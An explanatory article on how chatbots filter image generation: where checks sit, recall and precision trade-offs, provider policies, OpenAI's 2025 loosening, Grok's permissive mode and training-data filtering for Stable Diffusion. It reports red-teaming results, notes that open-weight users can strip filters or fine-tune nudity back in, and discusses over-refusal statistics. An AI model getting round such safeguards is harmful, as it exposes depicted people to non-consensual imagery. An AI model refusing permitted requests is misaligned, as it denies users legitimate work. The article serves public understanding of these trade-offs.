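# Content filtering of image generation in chatbots

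## How a chatbot makes an image and where it can be stopped

Content filtering of image generation means checking both what people ask a chatbot to draw and what it draws, and blocking whatever the provider forbids. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok from xAI (part of SpaceX since February 2026) make and edit pictures on request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products.

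A filter is any automatic check that can stop or change an image request, an uploaded picture or a finished image. It enforces the provider's written policy, which may be stricter or looser than the law. A request or image that breaks the policy is a violation, whether or not it is legal. Every filter makes some mistakes. A stricter filter blocks more fake photographs of real people, but it also blocks more acceptable requests, such as a history teacher's request for a battlefield scene. The main question about these filters is what a provider gains and loses by making them stricter or looser, and who is worse off as a result.

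### From the typed message to the displayed picture

In the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched in October 2023, two models handled image requests. GPT-4, the chat model, conversed with the user, while DALL·E 3, the image generator, only turned text into pictures. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's published account of the model's risks, safeguards and test results, describes the process. Suppose a user asks for a poster for a village bake sale. GPT-4 interprets the message and writes a prompt, the text instruction for the image generator. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 to add detail to vague requests, so the prompt might be a paragraph about a striped awning, a row of pies and hand-painted lettering. ChatGPT sends the prompt to DALL·E 3 and shows the resulting picture in the conversation. If the user asks for more pies, GPT-4 writes a new prompt and DALL·E 3 makes another picture.

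Users never address the generator directly, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Now add a walrus* (2023), within weeks of the launch. Customers who used DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's cloud service could not turn the rewriting off either. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the service always generates a revised prompt, returns it to the customer, and may word it differently each time. The provider can therefore check both the user's text and the rewritten one. The rewriting can also act as a filter. ChatGPT, for example, removed the names of public figures and described branded goods in generic terms. Because the wording varies, the same message can produce an acceptable picture on one attempt and a blocked one on the next.

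Later versions added steps to this process. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and make several images from one prompt. Web material that the user neither typed nor uploaded can then shape the picture.

### A separate generator, or one inside the chat model

DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model. To train such a model, developers add random noise to pictures and teach a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, using the prompt to guide each step.

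In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a different kind of image generator, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes as an autoregressive model inside GPT-4o, the chat model of the time. An autoregressive model builds its output in sequence. A language model does this by predicting each token, a small piece of text, from the tokens before it, and tokens that stand for parts of an image can join the same sequence. heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* points to an earlier autoregressive image generator, Google's Parti, from 2022. In ChatGPT, the model holding the conversation now also made the picture and could build on text and images from earlier in the chat. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) gives the example of a video game character who keeps the same appearance through several rounds of changes.

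The two designs probably overlap. In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell diffusion images from autoregressive ones, and it consistently labelled GPT-4o's pictures as diffusion images. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o pairs an autoregressive model with a diffusion stage that produces the final pixels. OpenAI published a sample picture of a whiteboard with the same arrangement sketched on it. *VTBench* (2025) favours a unified autoregressive design over a diffusion pipeline, partly because GPT-4o tended to turn unreadable text into coherent language when asked for an exact copy. That also seems compatible with a hybrid, since a language model could choose the words before a diffusion stage drew them. These conclusions are all inferred from outputs. For Images 2.0, OpenAI declined to say whether the model uses diffusion, autoregression or both, according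 to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. The same article gave 12 May 2026 as the date for DALL·E 3's retirement.

How a generator makes the pixels matters less for filtering than the input it works from. With native generation, the chat model still calls an image tool, and OpenAI places a check just after that call. But DALL·E 3 worked from one self-contained paragraph, which a text check could cover in full. A native generator may act on "make it more like the earlier one", which refers to a picture several turns back, so a check on the latest message alone would miss what the user is asking for.

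### Why editing a photograph carries different risks

Native generation also made it common to create images from uploaded photographs. In *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, Willison tried the new model by uploading a selfie and asking it to add a bear, and it put a grizzly over his shoulder. Most edits are about as harmless.

When a user uploads a photograph, the model can copy the face in it. From text alone, it can produce a recognisable likeness mainly of people who appear often in its training data, which in practice means famous people. With uploads, anyone who has a photograph of a classmate, colleague or former partner can ask for an altered version without that person's consent. The most serious result is a non-consensual intimate image, which is a sexual or undressed picture of a real person made or shared without their agreement.

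An edit request also has two parts, a picture and a written instruction, and either can look harmless on its own. "Change the background to a courtroom" is harmless when the photograph shows an actor in costume, but the same instruction may produce fake news when it shows a serving minister. OpenAI's checks for a later version therefore include analyzing the uploaded image and the instruction together, according to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*.

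Better editing increases the potential for harm. In OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a product manager at Higgsfield AI praises edits that keep the character, composition and visual identity of the original. Advertisers and film-makers need this consistency, but so does anyone who wants to make a convincing false picture of a real person.

Under OpenAI's launch rules of March 2025, ChatGPT could generate a photorealistic image of a child from a text description, within the limits of its other policies, but it would not edit an uploaded photograph of a child. To enforce the ban on editing, OpenAI built a classifier, a model that sorted every uploaded image into one of three categories: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child.

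### Where a check can sit

Along the path from training to the finished picture and beyond, a provider can intervene at seven points:

1. Training data. The developer can remove sexual or violent pictures before training, so that the model learns less about drawing them.
2. The chat model. It can decline to call the image generator at all, which is a chat-model refusal.
3. The prompt. In a prompt check, a classifier or another model judges the request before an image exists.
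4. The uploaded picture. A check can judge it alone or together with the instruction.
5. The finished image. An output check judges the picture before the user sees it.
6. The account. A provider can respond to a pattern of misuse by suspending the user. In November 2026 OpenAI announced warnings that come with a 24-hour pause for people who try to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). CSAM is illegal to make or possess in most countries, in most cases even when AI generated it.
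7. Publication. The provider can attach provenance marking, which is metadata or an invisible watermark recording that AI made the image. If the chatbot posts to a social network, the provider can also hold back the post.

A check before generation saves the computation needed to make the picture, but it can examine only the request. OpenAI ran into this limit while building an output check for DALL·E 3. It first labelled its training pictures as safe or unsafe according to their prompts, but found that prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce safe pictures and that innocuous words could lead to forbidden ones.

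Providers therefore use more than one check. In a test of Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce violations, an automated grader classified 685 of 3,112 images as policy violations. OpenAI reports that the image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658, because the prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed. Both checks missed the remaining 27. These figures depend on the grader, because the 685 exclude any violations it missed.

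### Four outcomes, recall and precision

Any check that blocks or passes a request has four possible outcomes. It can block a violation (a correct block), pass an allowed request (a correct pass), pass a violation (a miss), or block an allowed request (a false block). Blocking requests that the policy allows is called over-blocking or, in many papers, over-refusal. The invented numbers below describe a filter that handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 are violations.

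| | Filter blocks | Filter passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 correct blocks | 10 misses | 100 |
| Allowed requests | 198 false blocks | 9,702 correct passes | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the filter catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of the filter's blocks that were real violations, here 90 out of 288, or about 31 percent. The filter wrongly refuses only 2 percent of allowed requests, yet more than two thirds of its blocks are mistakes because allowed requests outnumber violations by 99 to 1.

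Precision therefore depends on the share of requests that are violations as well as on the filter. If 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were violations and the filter erred at the same rates, it would correctly block 900 requests and wrongly block 180, for a precision of 83 percent. A developer who tests a filter on a set full of violations will measure a higher precision than the filter will have in ordinary use.

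Many classifiers return a score, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking starts. For example, the free moderation model described in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a score for each category of harm as well as a yes-or-no flag. Lowering the cut-off in the invented example might raise correct blocks from 90 to 98 and false blocks from 198 to 990. The provider would then refuse 99 more legitimate requests for each additional violation it stopped.

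Providers deliberately accept some false alarms in order to miss fewer prohibited images. OpenAI tested its classifier for uploaded photographs on close to 4,000 images and reported a recall of 97 percent and a precision of 80 percent for photorealistic children. The set contained 1,113 such pictures, so the classifier missed about 33 and wrongly labelled about 270 others as children. OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children and acknowledged that it might flag young-looking adults, who would then be unable to edit pictures of themselves.

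Adding another check, like lowering a cut-off, can reduce unsafe results but increase wrongful refusals. OpenAI replayed conversations from red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to obtain forbidden output. With prompt and output checks alone, 4.5 percent of the results were unsafe and 5.9 percent were wrongful refusals. When the chat model could also refuse requests, unsafe results fell to 2.9 percent and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 percent. On prompts meant to reflect real-world use, the extra check made little difference. Unsafe results fell from 7.1 to 6.8 percent and wrongful refusals rose from 0.4 to 0.7 percent.

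A better classifier can reduce false positives without increasing false negatives, or the reverse. OpenAI estimated that its November 2026 CSAM classifier would flag 48 percent fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, Newsroom America reported. That would roughly double the share of flagged images that are abusive.

A system can also answer a forbidden request with an acceptable picture instead of blocking or fulfilling it. OpenAI reports that in tests of one version of Images 2.5, 77.0 percent of prompts written to produce violations ended in a safe image, 21.9 percent in a block, and 1.09 percent in a violation that would have reached the user. This approach gives a person with a bad purpose something harmless. But if the system misreads a legitimate request, the user gets a picture they did not ask for, and a count of blocks will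 not include the error.

### Who bears the cost

False blocks harm users first. Most lose a poster or waste a quarter of an hour, but the harm is greater when a flag also affects the account. A wrongful flag for child abuse is serious even if the only penalty is a day's suspension.

Images that filters miss mainly harm the people depicted. These people did not choose the chatbot or agree to its terms, and they may not know the image exists. OpenAI tried to block all images of adult public figures in DALL·E 3, but began to allow them in 2025. It let those who objected opt out, which leaves it to the person depicted to find out and act.

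Fake photographs of events can mislead the public, but a strict filter also blocks some images that are useful for education, history, satire and political speech. OpenAI cited these uses to justify the looser rule on public figures.

Both kinds of error also hurt the provider, which can lose customers after too many refusals and face legal trouble or damage to its reputation after a harmful image spreads. At 4 billion images a week, one wrong decision per thousand would mean about 4 million errors a week. The provider is more likely to hear about false blocks, because users notice them at once and can complain or switch to a rival. A miss usually comes to light only if someone finds the image and reports it. Outsiders know even less unless the provider publishes its error rates. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports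 that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new child abuse images, and welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish test results for its new classifier as a rare exception.

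## What providers allow and forbid

OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft all forbid sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images of adults. Their other written policies differ considerably, most of all on nudity and on pictures of real people made without their permission.

### The written rules compared

Most of the companies spread their rules over several documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover all its products, and its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) deals specifically with images. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is a general policy that also applies to images made in Gemini. xAI now issues its terms under the name SpaceXSI, and SpaceXSI's acceptable use policy (2026) took effect in August. Microsoft's terms of use (2025) contain the rules for its chatbot Copilot, while its *Frequently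 asked questions* covers Bing Image Creator, a separate image tool.

| | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Adults allowed unless they opt out; no impersonation or election interference | No specific rule; no impersonation meant to deceive | No specific rule; no pornographic, defamatory or deceptive depictions | Copilot users need the person's permission; celebrities can ask Image Creator to limit images tied to their names |
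| Private people in uploaded photographs | Explicit consent required | Using someone's image without consent counts as a violation | No undressing, sexualising or deceptive impersonation; no general consent rule | Permission required |
| Adult nudity | Erotic images blocked | No content made for pornography or sexual gratification; exceptions possible for art and education | Forbidden for real people; no ban for invented adults | No adult content |
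| Violence and hateful symbols | Fictional violence generally allowed, photorealistic gore restricted; hateful symbols allowed in critical, educational or neutral contexts | No incitement to violence or hate speech; same exceptions possible | No promotion of terrorism or of serious harm to people; no rule on hateful symbols | No gore or hateful content |
| Living artists' styles | Refused | No specific rule; users must respect intellectual property | No specific rule; users must respect intellectual property | Artists can ask Image Creator to limit images tied to their names |

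The OpenAI entries on nudity, violence, hateful symbols and artists' styles come from its March 2025 system card, in which OpenAI said it would adjust its policies as it learned how people used the tool.

Meta controls the use of people's likenesses partly by checking who the user is. Meta's *AI Disclosures* (2024) describes a feature that draws users in new settings from photographs of themselves. Under its later verification terms, Meta (2025) compares the photographs a user supplies with live ones taken during setup to confirm that they show the same person. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* describes an internal Meta standards document that covered three sexualised requests about the singer Taylor Swift. Meta's system was to reject two outright and could answer the third with a different picture of her.

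Meta's face comparison is a rough test of consent, but it works only for people who want pictures of themselves. No filter can tell from a photograph of two friends whether the second friend agreed to the edit, so providers rely mostly on the user's word and on later complaints. OpenAI asks users of Sora, its video generator, to attest that the people in an uploaded picture have consented, according to *Creating with Sora safely*. Google has a form for people whose likeness someone else has generated or altered in the Gemini app, but does not accept requests to remove content through it. Such consent rules give a provider grounds to suspend an account but do little to prevent the picture from being made.

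A written ban can also be much broader than what the provider tries to block. Read literally, Copilot's terms forbid caricaturing a prime minister without permission. Yet Microsoft invites celebrities to ask for limits on images tied to their names in Image Creator, which would be unnecessary if the tool never drew them. A filter's measured recall therefore depends on whether the tester counts such a caricature as a violation.

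### OpenAI's change of March 2025

DALL·E's technical block on public figures meant that a teacher could not get even a harmless cartoon of a sitting president for a lesson on elections. OpenAI dropped the block for adult public figures when it launched image generation in GPT-4o on 25 March 2025. ChatGPT could then draw a politician or an actor from a name alone, under the same safeguards that applied to edited photographs of people. These safeguards ruled out, for example, erotic images, hateful images and some violent ones. OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who were minors.

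Besides images of famous people, ChatGPT began to accept requests involving hateful symbols and racial features, which OpenAI had earlier rejected as too controversial or harmful, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT’s safeguards around image creation* (2025).

OpenAI was more cautious about artists and children. It refused requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, citing artists' concern that their names alone were enough to produce an imitation. The refusal did not extend to studios, so users could still make the pictures that made the launch famous, which were in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. An animator whose work defines a studio's look might reasonably find that distinction unconvincing. The ban on editing uploaded photographs of children also covered group pictures. OpenAI designed its classifier to label any picture with both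 an adult and a child as "photorealistic child", so a parent could not retouch a family portrait.

The resulting rules treat the same politician differently depending on how the user supplies the likeness. ChatGPT may draw a senator from a typed name unless the senator has opted out. If the user uploads a photograph of the senator, OpenAI's guidance of July 2025 requires explicit consent before any edit. The distinction is partly reasonable, because anyone can be the subject of an uploaded photograph and most people have never heard of the opt-out form. But a good generator can produce a convincing fake from either a name or a photograph.

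Critics doubted that the opt-out would protect many people. Two weeks after the launch, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), noted a flood of generated public figures and suggested that politicians had either chosen not to opt out or did not know they could. Dead people cannot opt out. In October 2025 OpenAI stopped Sora 2 users from recreating Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice King objected, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. It also issued new Sora policies in response to Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies, according to MPR News (2025). Most people lack the public voice or organisational backing that these objectors had.

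An opt-out can also restrict satire, one of the uses OpenAI gave as a reason for the change, because a politician who dislikes being mocked can fill in the form to block cartoons of themselves. OpenAI's later rules allow less satire than its 2025 reasoning suggests. In the system card for Images 2.5, OpenAI lists religious satire and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things its safeguards should protect against.

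### Jang's argument, and how far it reaches

Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, defended the new rules in the week of the launch. Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, describes a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm. She argues first that staff at an AI company cannot foresee what people will want to make, and that after every launch they discover uses they had not thought of, some of them obvious in hindsight. She also thinks that safety discussions weigh risks and benefits unfairly. Her colleagues would catch themselves asking whether the world needs better memes when someone could use the same memes to hurt people. Jang objects to having to justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case. She adds that when a company refuses too much, nobody sees the jokes, lessons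 and friendships it has prevented.

Jang's most persuasive examples are refusals that were faintly insulting. Without clear guidelines, the earlier model had declined to make a person in a picture look heavier or to give them more Asian-looking eyes, which implied that being heavy or Asian was offensive. OpenAI let anyone the model could depict opt out, because Jang did not want the company to decide which public figures were important enough to deserve protection. She would not ban swastikas completely, because they appear in educational and cultural contexts, and said that OpenAI was working on better ways to recognise harmful uses. She accepted a cautious approach for minors, though she rejected it elsewhere.

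The argument works best when the harm is visible in the request or the picture. A sexual image of a child is harmful whatever the user says it is for. The same is almost true of a sexual image of an identifiable classmate, since the provider cannot verify consent and can safely assume there is none. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous in themselves. In these cases, a rule aimed at real-world harm has the same effect as a blanket refusal.

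Many other harms depend on how the user uses the image. The same realistic picture of a minister in handcuffs can be satire on a comedian's poster and disinformation on a fake news site. A picture of a friend made to look heavier can be a shared joke or the start of bullying at school. OpenAI acknowledges in its March 2025 system card that users may find ways to harass someone that only the target would recognise. A drawing of an empty swing would pass a content filter, but it could be very cruel if someone sent it to a bereaved parent.

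Several written rules depend on this kind of later fact. OpenAI forbids using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", and Google forbids impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Whether a picture confuses anyone depends on its caption and audience, which don't exist yet when the filter runs. So in practice a filter built on Jang's principle has to rely on a guess about what people usually do with such pictures. That can still be better than refusing them all, but it will let through some harm that no improvement in the classifier would prevent.

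OpenAI's own tests suggest that violence and hate are harder to judge than sexual content. In human red teaming for erotic images, letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to the other checks, reduced unsafe results from 2.9 to 2.1 percent and raised wrongful refusals from 8.8 to 11.6 percent. For violent, abusive or hateful images, it reduced unsafe results from 8.6 to 4.8 percent but raised wrongful refusals from 8.3 to 20.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts were different, but it fits OpenAI's admission that it is hard to separate bullying from self-deprecating humour, or gratuitous gore from documentary violence.

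OpenAI has kept moving in the direction Jang described. According to its card for Images 2.5, the company shifted its evaluations from matching images against a list of forbidden categories to estimating the risk of real harm. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that OpenAI made its policies stricter for video than for images because of the added realism, motion and sound.

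### Adult content at xAI and OpenAI

xAI made looseness part of Grok's identity early on. When Grok gained image generation in August 2024, through a model called Flux from the company Black Forest Labs, users shared pictures of Donald Trump as Rambo and Mickey Mouse driving a Tesla. Fortune (2024) judged that the hands-off approach was central to the product's appeal. In January 2026 Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) still described Grok as a tool that presents itself as less restrained than its competitors.

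The clearest example of this approach was the "spicy" setting of Grok Imagine, xAI's image and short-video generator. At the announcement on 30 July 2025, an xAI employee wrote that the videos had "a spicy mode that can do nudity", but the post seems to have disappeared later, according to Time (2025). Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s Grok Imagine launches 'Spicy Mode' for AI‑generated adult videos* (2025) reported that the beta version opened to SuperGrok and Premium+ subscribers on iOS on 6 August. With the setting on, Grok produced sexualised content and partial nudity, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*.

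xAI's written policy was stricter than the product. Since January 2025 xAI had forbidden users to depict "likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". Yet when Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, first tried the spicy setting, it gave her topless videos of Taylor Swift although she had not asked for nudity. The anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN quoted her account in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, which argues that the tool lets any user commit abuse.

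Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote on X in January 2026 that Grok, with adult content switched on, was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real people, in line with R-rated films. In American cinemas, people under 17 need a parent or adult guardian with them to see an R-rated film. The comparison makes the rule sound familiar and moderate, but it leaves out how a film gets its rating. The actors have agreed to appear, and a board watches the finished film before rating it. Grok makes a new picture for each request, and only an automatic check screens it before the user sees it.

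The August 2026 policy does not contain Musk's limit. After users digitally undressed real people en masse on X in January, xAI added a ban on "undressing or nudifying real persons". It also removed a phrase that let people use the service "as you see fit" within the listed limits. But the ban on pornographic likenesses is now listed under privacy and publicity rights, which only real people have, so the policy sets no limit on nudity for invented adults. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found fully explicit Grok videos, well past an R rating, of what appeared to be synthetic women.

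OpenAI announced a plan for adult content in ChatGPT in October 2025 that does not appear to have included images. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "erotica" for verified adults and denied that ChatGPT would become a porn generator, TechSpot reported. Weatherbed's *OpenAI’s adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic* described a mode apparently limited to written erotica. OpenAI shelved the mode indefinitely in March 2026, before launch, and said it first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) gives two further reasons: Grok's troubles had alarmed investors, and ChatGPT's system for predicting users' ages was wrong more than 10 percent of the time.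 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date as of September.

### Arguments for loose and strict rules

Much of what a strict filter refuses is ordinary in other media. Newspapers print unflattering caricatures without asking the subject, history textbooks reproduce swastikas, and museums display nudes. When a few companies apply tighter rules to billions of pictures, they narrow what people can easily express, without any public body's agreement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that Altman made a version of this argument for adult content. The reasoning is that if adults may read or watch something, a software company needs a good reason to forbid them to make it in private.

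Filtering can hinder art in small, practical ways. In a post on Microsoft's support forum, *bing controled by wokism* (Costa, 2026), a game designer preparing a Second World War campaign complained that Bing would draw his heroes but not his villains, one of whom was an SS officer in uniform. This is one user's account, and Microsoft's rules may not have been to blame. Its Image Creator policy forbids hate speech that attacks people for traits such as race or religion, and a villain in a war game does not do that. The filter may have been cruder than the policy. If so, the designer needed a filter that followed the policy more closely, and loosening the policy would not necessarily have helped him.

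The strongest argument for strict rules concerns the person depicted. An adult who requests a nude of a colleague, rather than of an invented character, involves someone who never agreed to take part and gains nothing from it. The losses are also unequal, since a satirist whom ChatGPT refuses can draw the cartoon or use another tool, but a woman cannot make her colleagues forget a fake nude of her that they have seen. The provider's role also differs from a social network's because its own system produces the image. An expert quoted by Dawn called this "clearly a different question", morally and technically, from letting a user post troubling material, even if the law was unsettled.

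Providers cannot require consent for every image of a real person, however, because any head of government could then forbid caricatures of themselves. It makes more sense for the requirement to depend on the kind of picture. Sexual images of real people should always need consent, and refusing them does very little harm to satire or education, but a recognisable cartoon of a politician should not need it. The hard cases are realistic, non-sexual fakes of real people, where the harm depends on how the picture circulates.

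The autonomy argument for allowing adult nudity is sound for invented people, but the rule it supports is difficult to enforce. A filter enforcing Microsoft's ban on adult content only has to recognise nudity, while one enforcing xAI's rule must also determine whether the naked person is real. That may be manageable for a film star or a face in an uploaded photograph, but it is much harder for a private person described in words, because the system cannot determine whether anyone matching the description exists.

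## Removing abilities from the model itself

If a model could not draw nudity at all, the provider would not have to work out whether a naked person in a picture is real. Developers have tried to remove such abilities by taking forbidden pictures out of the training data and by altering a trained model so that it no longer responds to a concept such as nudity. Either method would leave fewer forbidden pictures for later checks to catch, but both can make the model worse at drawing things that the policy allows.

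### Filtering the training pictures

OpenAI published a detailed account of how it filtered the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. The model learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet, too many for people to check, so OpenAI trained classifiers to find graphic violence and sexual content. Staff defined each category and collected a few hundred examples of pictures that did and did not fit it. To reduce false alarms, people then labelled pictures that the classifier had flagged at a very low cut-off, most of which were harmless. OpenAI also searched for pictures to label that resembled violations the classifier tended to miss.

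For the final pass, OpenAI set a cut-off that favoured recall over precision. The filters removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's policy. OpenAI accepted the loss because it could train a model on more data later, whereas removing something a model has already learned is much harder.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and graphic content, but it also drew fewer women. When asked for a chief executive, the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew men almost exclusively. This may be because filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and of "man" by only 6 percent. OpenAI suspected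 that the dataset showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased.

Those percentages do not fully explain the missing women. If the two words had been equally common at the start, "woman" would still have made up about 48 percent of their combined uses after filtering. Either the filters removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model amplified a small imbalance.

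OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. It gives the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50 percent of the cats and 75 percent of the dogs, two cats remain for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. To avoid listing every affected group by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. It then gave each picture this weight:

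weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Here P is the probability that the classifier assigns after seeing the image. If it assigns 0.8 to the unfiltered dataset and 0.2 to the filtered one, the image counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak so that it would learn which broad kinds of image had become rarer rather than copy the filters' decisions. After reweighting, the frequencies of the two words differed from their original levels by only 1 percent, in opposite directions. But reweighting cannot restore the removed images, so the model still has fewer examples from which to learn to draw women.

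For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI loosened its broad training-data filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more data for training and reduced the model's bias against drawing women.

Removing a lot of data does not always make a model worse. OpenAI also deleted near-duplicates from DALL·E 2's dataset, because earlier models had sometimes copied pictures that appeared many times. This removed almost a quarter of the data, yet human evaluators slightly preferred the resulting model. OpenAI tested that model on 50,000 prompts from the training data and found no copied pictures.

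### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight models, so anyone can download them, run them and remove the developer's filters. Early versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned pictures on the web, compiled by the non-profit LAION. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the dataset contained many hundreds of known child abuse images. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers searched mainly by comparing hashes, or digital fingerprints, with those of known abuse images, so they did not have to view any. They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest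 Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*.

LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version the following August. LAION (2024) compared its links with 16.2 million hashes from two child protection organisations, as well as Thiel's own list, and removed 2,236 links. It called this an upper limit on the known material, since many of the links were probably dead. LAION had filtered the original dataset for CSAM before publishing it, and concluded that current filters alone were not reliable enough. Hash lists help, but they cover only images that someone has already found.

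It is unclear how much these images affected the models. Stability AI said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child safety organisation Thorn still considers Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk, citing the CSAM in its training data and the mixture of sexually explicit pictures of adults with harmless pictures of children. The mixture may matter more, since the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, notes that a model can combine the concepts of children and sexual activity even without examples of abuse. The report adds that repeated copies of an abuse image are a problem because they reinforce images of specific victims.

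Deleting every abuse image from the training data would not stop a model from making new ones, because it can combine what it learned from sexual pictures with what it learned from pictures of children. The developer would also have to remove either the sexual pictures or the pictures of children. Data filtering cannot prevent many other violations. A fake photograph of a minister's arrest combines a minister, a police officer and handcuffs, all of which a model needs for legitimate pictures. Filtering also cannot remove a person's face from a photograph that a user uploads after training. It works best for things that are recognisable on sight, such as nudity and gore.

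### What Stable Diffusion users lost

Stability AI removed sexual pictures from its training data. When it released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users, "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. NSFW, short for "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content. The company used a classifier to estimate the probability that each picture was unsafe, with a cut-off of 0.1, which Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls conservative. LAION later judged 0.45 low enough to remove most sexual content from its own dataset.

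The strict cut-off also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledges that users had to work harder to get good human figures. Some users accused the company of censorship, and Unstable Diffusion, a community that makes sexual images, planned to raise money for its own unrestricted models. Users also complained that they could no longer imitate particular artists, but the filter did not cause this. Mostaque attributed it to a change in how the model encoded text (Fortune, 2022).

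Stability AI relaxed the filter within weeks. For version 2.1, it trained the model further with the cut-off raised from 0.1 to 0.98, according to Microsoft's catalogue entry for the model. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, but it had also added data and training, so the relaxed filter may not explain all of the improvement. Most of the abuse images that LAION later identified scored above 0.99, so even the relaxed filter would have removed them.

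A similar dispute followed the release of Stable Diffusion 3 in June 2024. Stability AI had again removed explicit pictures before training, according to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* describes how users soon filled forums with pictures of mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies. Many blamed the removal of nude pictures from the training data. Justin Maier, the head of Civitai, a site for sharing modified models, agreed, but 404 Media could not confirm the cause. Stability AI admitted in its *License Update* to problems with body poses and with words that were too rare in the training set. Excessive filtering or other gaps in the data could have caused both.

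Civitai temporarily banned Stable Diffusion 3 over its licence, not its filtering. Maier then joined other developers in an initiative to build openly licensed models. Users who only wanted the nudity back could more easily fine-tune the model, which means training it further on pictures of their choice. Mostaque had pointed this out to critics of version 2. Removing an ability is most valuable in an open-weight model, where users can switch off every later check, but they can also put the ability back.

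The filtering also left Stable Diffusion 3 able to produce pornography. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, making two images per prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 produced at least one explicit image for 83 percent of the pornographic prompts, compared with 98 percent for version 1.4. The comparison is somewhat unfair to version 3, because the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on it or on another recent model. PixArt-alpha produced explicit images for only 21 percent of the pornographic prompts, but it produced forbidden images for 93 percent of those about weapons and conflict.

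### Erasing a concept from a finished model

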